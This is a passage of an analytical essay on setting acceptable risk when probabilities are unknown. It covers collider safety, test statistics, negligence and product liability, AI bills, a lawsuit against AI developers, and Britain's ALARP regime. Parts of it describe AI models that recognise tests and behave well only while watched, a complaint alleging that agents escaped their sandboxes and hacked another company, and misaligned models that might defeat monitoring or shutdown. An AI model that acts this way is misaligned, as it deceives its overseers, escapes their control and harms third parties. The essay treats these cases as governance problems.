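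An earlier collider gives some reason to think that the risk could be low even if the safety argument is flawed. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument counted the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. One case can't show how often the risk is this small when experts have missed a flaw.

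Michelangelo Mangano, a member of CERN's second review group, once spoke of a probability of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure might come from a calculation that assumes the physics is right, but it isn't credible as the overall chance of disaster, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

### What a clean test record can establish

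For many products, people can run trials instead of relying on an argument. If a system fails at a constant rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* equals 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, statisticians can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were higher, all *n* trials would succeed less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

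*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used the rule of three to plan its sample. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

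The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Under regulatory guidance, drug companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody had in the trials but patients reported later. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

For a permanent harm, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure per use may be too high. If a product failed once in a million uses on average, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses would be 63 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of any failure over the product's lifetime is below 1 percent, testers would need to run about 300 times as many trials as the product will ever have uses.

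The same arithmetic applies to cosmic rays. If each of the 100,000 times they have repeated the collider's programme on Earth counts as one trial, the rule of three only puts the chance of disaster below about 3 in 100,000. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the Sun has been through about a billion repetitions, which would lower the limit to 3 in a billion. Both limits assume that the natural collisions represent the artificial ones, and neither accounts for the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found.

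### When tests do not represent use

A million trials under the same conditions provide little evidence about other conditions. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard programming libraries with a mistake that nobody found for nine years. The routine failed only on very large lists, so testers could have run it on short lists forever without seeing a failure. Adding large lists to the tests could have exposed the mistake, but testers would have had to suspect that size mattered.

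The problem is worse if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the camera's records don't show how fast they drive elsewhere. If a system fails only when nobody is testing it, it will pass every test, and more tests will bring 3/*n* closer to zero without changing the failure rate in use.

Häggström raises two problems with testing AI models for safety. No finite set of tests can cover every situation that users will create. Some evidence also suggests that current models can recognise a test, and a model that can do so might behave well only while it is being tested. Developers can then trust a good result only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them, which is what they wanted to find out. Häggström concludes that such testing is, strictly speaking, useless. That is too strong, because a test in which the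 model does something dangerous is still informative, even if a clean record is not.

### Bounding a risk by theory, design and analogy

Showing that a torch battery can't electrocute a child doesn't require three million trials, because the voltage is too low to drive a dangerous current through dry skin. A toy maker who uses only such batteries has limited the harm by design. The limit in the ignition argument was also derived from theory, without a test ignition.

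Engineers can also use theory to find a dangerous weakness in a design before there are any accident statistics. HSE describes a reactor design in which a loss of coolant speeds up nuclear fission, which produces more heat and can lead to a runaway reaction. This weakness was one of the main causes of the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

Regulators can also compare a new hazard with a familiar one that resembles it. HSE does this, and requires stringent controls. When it has only animal data on a toxic chemical, it adds a safety factor before setting limits for people. The choice of cases affects how reliable the comparison is. HSE warns that too small a sample of past accidents can mislead, while too broad a sample includes accidents that developed differently.

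All of these limits rest on arguments that could also be flawed. Having several arguments that fail independently reduces this risk. If the report that gave one in a billion had a second, independent argument, and each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only one time in a million. If the risk of harm in that case were still one in a thousand, flaws would add one in a billion to the total risk instead of one in a million. But if both arguments relied on the same assumption, and it had a one in 10,000 chance of being false, flaws would add at least one in 10 million.

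The people who check an argument need to be independent as well. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams should criticise each other's work over several rounds. CERN's second review had a weakness by that standard, because its treatment of black holes relied on a paper that Mangano, a member of the review group, had co-written.

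## How courts and statutes decide whether a risk is reasonable

A judge has to decide an injury claim even if nobody can supply a reliable probability. In most accident cases the judge applies the law of *negligence*, under which people pay for harm they caused by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. American legislators have borrowed its language of "unreasonable risk" for bills about AI models.

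### The four factors and Hand's formula

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges develop much of the law case by case, weigh four factors when deciding whether a risk is reasonable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) lists them as the likelihood of the harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and the effect of those precautions on the usefulness of the activity. It illustrates the last factor with a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, which would greatly reduce road deaths but make cars nearly useless.

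The severity of a possible injury can decide a case even when its likelihood stays the same. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker who was already blind in one eye lost the sight of the other when a chip of metal flew into it. The employer did not normally give garage workers goggles. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the employer should have given them to this man because, although a chip was no more likely to hit him than anyone else, an injury to his good eye could leave him completely blind.

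The American judge Learned Hand turned the factors into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sunk with a cargo of flour, while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the barge's owner should have kept someone on board if the burden of doing so, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

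*B* < *P* × *L*

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so Hand thought it fair to require someone on board during working hours. A precaution's burden includes any usefulness it takes away. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the burden should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. If a safeguard lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *P* to *P*′ at a burden *B*, the defendant has a duty to take it when *B* < (*P* − *P*′) × *L*.

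The care owed is therefore proportional to the probability of an accident. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage and a safeguard would prevent it completely.

| Probability of the accident | Most that the formula requires the defendant to spend |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |

If the evidence only places the probability somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, the most the formula requires a defendant to spend on precautions also varies a thousandfold. It would require a $1 million safeguard at the high end of that range but not at the low end. It would still require a $5,000 safeguard anywhere in the range. For a harm like human extinction, people would also disagree about *L*, the size of the loss.

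In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand remarked that people could in theory estimate the probability of harm from statistics, but that the statistics never exist. Fraser and Bello y Villarino likewise find that courts rarely do the calculation. Judges instead try to avoid precautions that are obviously too little or too much for the risk.

The burden of proof becomes important when the disproportion isn't obvious, because the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant was careless. A claimant whose case depends on a probability of one in a thousand may lose if the evidence fits one in a million equally well, so an unknown probability tends to favour whoever created the risk.

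Following common practice does not by itself protect a defendant from liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Although few tugs carried one, the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by pointing out that its competitors lacked it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk already have some legal force, because courts can use them as evidence of reasonable practice.

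### A cricket ball and an oil spill

In 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground in Manchester hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone in the road outside. Players had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords rejected Stone's claim because a reasonable person could disregard such a small risk.

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil was hard to ignite on water, but welding on a nearby wharf set it alight, and the fire damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that a fire had seemed possible only in very exceptional circumstances. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, still held the ship's operator liable. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person neglects a small risk only for a valid reason,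 such as the expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because stopping the leak would have cost nothing and the discharge was illegal and wasted oil.

Hand's formula fits both results, since the expected loss was small in each case but only the cricket club faced a real burden in taking precautions. It fits the reasoning in *Bolton v Stone* less well, because Lord Reid said that the difficulty of precautions should not count, and that a club which could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all.

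For a very large harm, *Wagon Mound (No 2)* is the better guide. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some jurisdictions require no precautions against insignificant risks. This rule is sensible if "insignificant" refers to likelihood and severity together, but not if it refers to likelihood alone. A company could then ignore a one in 100,000 chance of starting an epidemic because a cricket club may ignore the same chance of bruising someone.

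### Defective designs

Someone injured by a product can often sue over its design instead of its maker's conduct. American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the *risk-utility* test, as the American Law Institute restated it in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under the *consumer-expectations* test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

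A court has applied the first approach to the table saw. Carlos Osorio injured his hand on a saw without finger-sensing technology and sued the maker for leaving it out. The maker objected that the technology would make a cheap, light saw heavier and much more expensive. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011). The jury weighed much the same costs and injuries as CPSC, which dropped its proposed rule in 2025.

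Osorio could point to an alternative that already existed. If an AI model caused harm because its developer had left out a filter that competitors use, the claimant could likewise point to that filter. But if the model had pursued aims of its own, the claimant might have to describe a training method that would have prevented this, and perhaps nobody knows one. The claimant could still argue that the developer should have released a less capable model or given fewer people access to it. American courts can also find a design defective even when no alternative exists, if the product is very dangerous and nearly useless, like a toy gun that fires hard pellets, but a general-purpose AI model has too many uses to fit that exception easily.

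The consumer expectations test works poorly for a new technology, because users have had little chance to form expectations. California's Supreme Court has limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Its version of the risk-utility test is more helpful to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody knows the probability of harm, this shift in the burden of proof could decide the case.

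American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product, although a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward in 2025. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants do not have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one as long as the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

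The directive still lets a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. The relevant time includes any period after release when the maker still controls the product, as a developer does when it can update a model.

A developer might argue that no existing test could have revealed its model's misalignment. The English High Court rejected a similar argument in 2001, under an older directive with much the same defence. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions before hospitals could screen for the virus. The court held that the defence did not apply because doctors already knew that some donated blood was infected, even if they could not tell which bags. Developers likewise know that training can produce a misaligned model. However, European courts may read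 the new directive differently, and a general warning about AI is less specific than what doctors knew about the virus.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts impose this *strict liability* for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Under the American Law Institute's more recent definition, such an activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care.

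Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide how much care was due. The company pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so it has a financial reason to estimate the risk as accurately as it can and take every precaution that is worth its cost. This makes strict liability suitable when a developer knows far more about its model than any judge does.

Alignment uncertainty partly fits the definition, since reasonable care may not remove it. A court would still have to find the risk "highly significant", which would require some view of the unknown probability. It would also have to decide which activity to consider, because using AI models is common but only a few companies train frontier models.

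### Why damages deter too little

Damages deter the largest harms least, relative to their size, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $100 million. A developer that cared only about its own money would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth fifty times its cost to everyone else.

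Insurance can fill part of the gap, since insurers may demand precautions before covering a risk. But insurers also have limited funds. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get money quickly but does not limit the damage. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If a catastrophe killed everyone or left no working courts, the developer would pay nothing.

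The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, when an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the catastrophe's expected cost while it still had money and a court still existed to collect it. In a simple version, the award is:

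punitive damages = expected loss that no one could collect ÷ probability of a near miss

If the expected loss is $10 billion and the release has a one in five chance of producing a near miss, the award is $50 billion, which the developer in the example could just about pay. If the chance is one in 100, the award is $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that they pay some of the cost at the time of release.

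The court would need to estimate the catastrophe's probability to set the award, so if estimates varied by a factor of a thousand, the damages would too. American law would also restrict these awards. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $10 million of harm, that guideline would allow less than $100 million in punitive damages. Large awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses.

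Legislatures could solve some of these problems by changing the rules on punitive damages and requiring companies to report incidents. Even then, the proposal would do little about a danger that gives no warning, such as a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it. It seems best suited to models that have many small failures before a large one.

### "Unreasonable risk" in American AI bills

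Legislators can forbid a risk before anyone is hurt. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing the most expensive AI models if there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Legislators had weakened an earlier draft, which required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, to require only "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

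New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An early State Senate version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) reports that the version that passed kept the ban. The early version would have required developers to describe how they tested for unreasonable risk, but it did not define the term.

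Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed and replaced the original article. The amended act does not ban deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk. Its closest provision is a statement of intent that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care, in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

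The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the required frameworks are identical to those under SB 53, which California adopted in 2025 after the veto. New York also cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

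Both laws let developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and neither sets a maximum. A state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but a developer with a lax framework can comply by following it honestly. New York's law does not let private citizens sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. If a model hurt someone, they could sue under those other laws and use the published framework as evidence of what the developer knew and which precautions it considered reasonable.

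The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would come closer to defining an acceptable risk. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with bipartisan support in July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. This is a form of expected-value test, but the bill gives no method for estimating probabilities that the evidence does not establish.

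The bill's definition is also less demanding than Hand's formula in one respect, because a model can pass without a safeguard that would prevent more expected loss than the burden it imposes. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 100, its expected catastrophic loss is 60, and a safeguard with a burden of 1 would halve that loss. The model passes the bill's test without the safeguard because 100 is more than 60. Hand's formula requires the safeguard because its burden of 1 is less than the 30 in expected loss it would prevent. A court could also make the bill's comparison under Hand's formula by treating not releasing the model as a precaution whose burden is the benefit people would lose.

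Licensed private verifiers would apply the test to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. It would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so its main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence.

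The bill does not itself prohibit the release of a model that fails the test, and it lets regulators decide when corrections are mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, which may include a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away. Courts would probably have to decide how far this power extends.

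House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A suit to stop the risk before the harm

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court in San Francisco. They want an injunction, a court order that would stop the companies from developing the most advanced models. Unlike damages, which come after the harm, an injunction would take effect while the companies and the court still exist.

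The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems. The day after they filed, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

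Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is about a 25 percent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". It also alleges that AI has already caused harm. In July 2026, according to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments and hacked into another company's platform.

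Amodei's estimate makes it hard for Anthropic to dismiss the danger as fanciful. But the estimate covers the whole future of AI, whereas a court applying Hand's formula would need to know how much an injunction would lower the probability of harm. That depends partly on what other developers would do, including those outside the court's reach. The hacking incidents are better evidence that developers can lose control of their models, though they do not show how often a loss of control would end in catastrophe.

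To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to the practice it is challenging, which may help the nonprofits.

Courts differ in how much proof they require before stopping a future harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whales and naval sonar, the US Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a temporary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe would probably fail that test, however large the loss. California's courts weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, so a severe enough harm could count for more. Under the FRONTIER Act,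 the federal government would not have to prove irreparable harm for a court to enforce the Secretary's emergency orders. The bill would bar states from newly requiring developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. But it would spare state laws that apply to businesses in general, so nonprofits could probably still sue under those laws.

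## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers call ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). An employer who leaves out a safeguard has to show that it was not reasonably practicable, which reverses the burden of proof that usually applies in negligence cases.

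### A collapse in a coal mine

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Part of an underground roadway had given way and killed a miner, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roads in all its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may refuse the safeguard only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

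HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, distinguishes ALARP from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safeguard only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the employer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits, so a safeguard can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

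Hand's formula for negligence can express the difference. If a safeguard with burden *B* lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *P* to *P*′, ALARP requires it unless

*B* > *k* × (*P* − *P*′) × *L*

An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is more than *k* times its benefit, where *k* is the *disproportion factor*. Hand's formula is the same comparison with *k* equal to 1.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the probability of harm. That uncertainty tends to help the defendant in a negligence case, but under ALARP it counts against the employer, who cannot show that the cost of a further precaution is grossly disproportionate to a risk of unknown size.

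### A safeguard that costs more than it saves

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 20 people. A safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 for the 25 years that the plant will run. The number of lives it can be expected to save is:

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 25 × 20 = 0.045

If preventing a death is worth an illustrative £2 million, the safeguard's benefit is £90,000. HSE bases such values on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, so they are not the price of a particular person's life. Its benchmark in 2001 was £1 million, meaning an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. It used twice that figure for deaths from cancer, because people seemed willing to pay more to avoid them.

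If the safeguard costs £500,000, it fails a plain cost-benefit test because it costs more than five times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company must spend up to £900,000, so it has to install the safeguard.

A real analysis would also adjust for when costs and benefits occur. In 2001, HSE discounted future costs and benefits by 6 percent a year, but raised the value of safety by 4 percent a year because people pay more for it as they grow richer. Together, these adjustments would reduce the £90,000 to about £71,000. The safeguard would then cost seven times its benefit, which is still within a factor of ten.

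On the cost side, the company may count buying, fitting and maintaining the safeguard, but not a deluxe version where a standard one would do. It must subtract any savings, such as those from less damage to property. It may also count profit lost while the plant is shut, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in October 2025. It may not argue that it can't afford the safeguard, because regulators hold rich and poor companies to the same standard.

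### How large a disproportion is gross

No statute or court has fixed the factor. ONR still refers its inspectors to figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is high.

HSE once gave its own inspectors similar numbers. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, set the factor at one or two for risks close to broadly acceptable and at least ten for risks close to unacceptable. Inspectors had to use their judgment for risks in between. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites covered by the regulations on major accidents, instead mentioned ten as a suggested upper limit. HSE has since withdrawn both documents.

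| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend | Is the £500,000 safeguard compulsory? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | £90,000 | No |
| 2 | £180,000 | No |
| 3 | £270,000 | No |
| 10 | £900,000 | Yes |

On Locke's figures, the company may refuse to pay if the 20 people are workers, because the factor is then at most three. If they are neighbours, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the accident every year, they face the highest risk that HSE thinks the public should bear. The factor is then about ten, so the company must pay.

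The estimate of probability can matter far more than the factor. HSE warned its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong tenfold or more. If the plant's true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year and the safeguard still removed nine-tenths of it, the benefit would be £900,000, and even plain cost-benefit analysis would require the safeguard. If the true risk were one in a million, the benefit would be £900, and the company would have to spend at most £9,000 even with a factor of ten.

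Partly for this reason, ONR treats ALARP as mainly a qualitative judgment and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as sufficient on its own. Its inspectors ask a company what more it could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do it. The company must adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard, and it can't choose a cheaper option that protects people less.

### Three regions and their limits

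HSE uses the annual risk of death to separate unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks. It considers 1 in 1,000 the most that any large group of workers should face for much of their careers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. This is far lower than the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

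HSE treats these figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of a fatal accident was about 1 in 21,000 for British construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for people in service industries. Most decisions therefore fall in the middle region, where employers have to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

The three regions combine ideas that HSE thinks work badly alone. The first is that everybody has a right to a minimum level of protection, which justifies an upper limit on risk whatever the benefits. But a regulator who relied only on this idea might base every decision on unrealistic worst cases. The second is that a safeguard's benefits should justify its cost. Used alone, this would set no upper limit on risk. The third is that employers should use state-of-the-art controls. Taken literally, this would require furniture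 makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

ONR points out that a company may do everything reasonably practicable to reduce a risk, as the ALARP duty requires, and still be left with an unacceptable one. If an ageing nuclear plant reaches that point, ONR expects the operator to stop running it unless every alternative is more dangerous. A company that ignores a cheap way to lower a broadly acceptable risk has still broken the law, though the regulator is unlikely to give the matter much attention.

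HSE rarely needs to ban an activity outright, but it has done so when no control was reliable enough. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, in 1967. The chemical passes straight from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very difficult to prevent.

Limits on each person's risk don't show how many people could die at once, so HSE has a separate limit for industrial disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from studies of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations to be just tolerable after improvements.

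### Precaution when the figures run out

A company cannot place a risk in one of the three regions if nobody can estimate it. HSE then invokes the precautionary principle, but only under two conditions. First, there must be good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. For example, the activity might resemble one known to be dangerous, or a sound theory might explain how it could cause harm. Second, the uncertainty must be so great that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes confidently enough to continue an ordinary risk assessment.

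When HSE cannot estimate a risk, it uses a scenario instead. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, regulators assume that it does and impose strict controls on exposure. As the likelihood of harm becomes more uncertain, they rely on it less. In the extreme case, they assume that the accident will happen and consider only its consequences. They demand stricter measures if the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations. If the benefits cannot justify the risks, they consider a ban.

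This method makes sense for a suspected carcinogen because employers already have effective measures such as ventilation and sealed containers. If the chemical turns out to be harmless, they have lost some money. Scenarios are harder to choose for a new kind of hazard. HSE allows anything from the "most likely" worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain people are, and the choice could decide whether an activity goes ahead.

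Alignment uncertainty seems to meet both conditions. Researchers can plausibly explain how training can give a model the wrong goals, and nobody can say with confidence how likely this is to cause serious harm. A developer who followed HSE's method would assume that the model is misaligned, then ask whether restricted access, monitoring and a way to shut it down would contain it. The developer would not need to know the probability of misalignment, but would need evidence that the safeguards work against a model capable of trying to defeat them. Without that evidence, the model would be more like 2-naphthylamine, which is banned, than like a carcinogen that may be used with controls.

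### Where the British rules stand

HSE has moved its 2001 document to the National Archive and is republishing the three-region framework as web pages. In 2025, it announced that it was also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

The gross disproportion test is less secure. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about factory workers whose hearing had been damaged by noise, a judgment in the UK Supreme Court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. A government taskforce took up the criticism in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the taskforce wanted the legal test to be whether a measure is proportionate to the risk, instead of whether it is grossly disproportionate. In the chemical plant example, this change would move the factor closer to one, and the company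 could probably refuse the £500,000 safeguard even if the people at risk were its neighbours.

The UK government responded in March 2026 that it would define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry, and promised to maintain protections for workers and the public. It planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. Ministers also told Parliament that an expert panel would review how the nuclear industry interprets HSE's three regions. The panel was due to report by June, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, by the law firm Reed Smith. But by 30 September some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late, as Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

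### As far as possible, or as far as reasonable

Under ALARP, a company can reject a safeguard because of its cost. European law on medical devices appeared for some years to forbid this. EU directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which engineers call AFAP. Many manufacturers followed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and its 2007 edition discussed ALARP as one approach. In 2012, the European edition gained annexes that described the conflict. According to these annexes, the directives did not let manufacturers take economic considerations into account or disregard risks they considered negligible.

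Read strictly, "as far as possible" (AFAP) has no obvious stopping point. The maker of a pacemaker can always run another year of tests or add another backup circuit. But an extra circuit might make the device too large to implant safely, and a very expensive pacemaker might leave some patients with none at all. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation partly addresses this by defining "as far as possible" to mean without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This rules out the oversized pacemaker, but it is less clear whether a manufacturer may refuse a safeguard only because it is expensive. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to set their own policy on acceptable risk and mentions both ALARP and AFAP as possible approaches.

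The drafters of the EU's AI Act faced the same choice. The European Commission's 2021 proposal told providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They thought it would burden providers disproportionately without making AI more trustworthy. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". A reasonableness test lets providers consider costs and benefits, and makes clear that deciding how much risk is acceptable involves values as well as engineering. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to have a say.

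The final Act adopted only part of this. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be "judged to be acceptable". It omits the word "reasonably" and sets no criterion for acceptability. It also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which resembles AFAP.

The tests can give different results for the same safeguard. In the table, each safeguard gives the chemical plant the same £90,000 benefit as before.

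| Test | Safeguard costing £500,000 | Safeguard costing £5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | Not required | Not required |
| ALARP with a factor of ten | Required | Not required |
| AFAP, read strictly | Required | Required |
| "Judged to be acceptable" | Depends on the criterion chosen | Depends on the criterion chosen |

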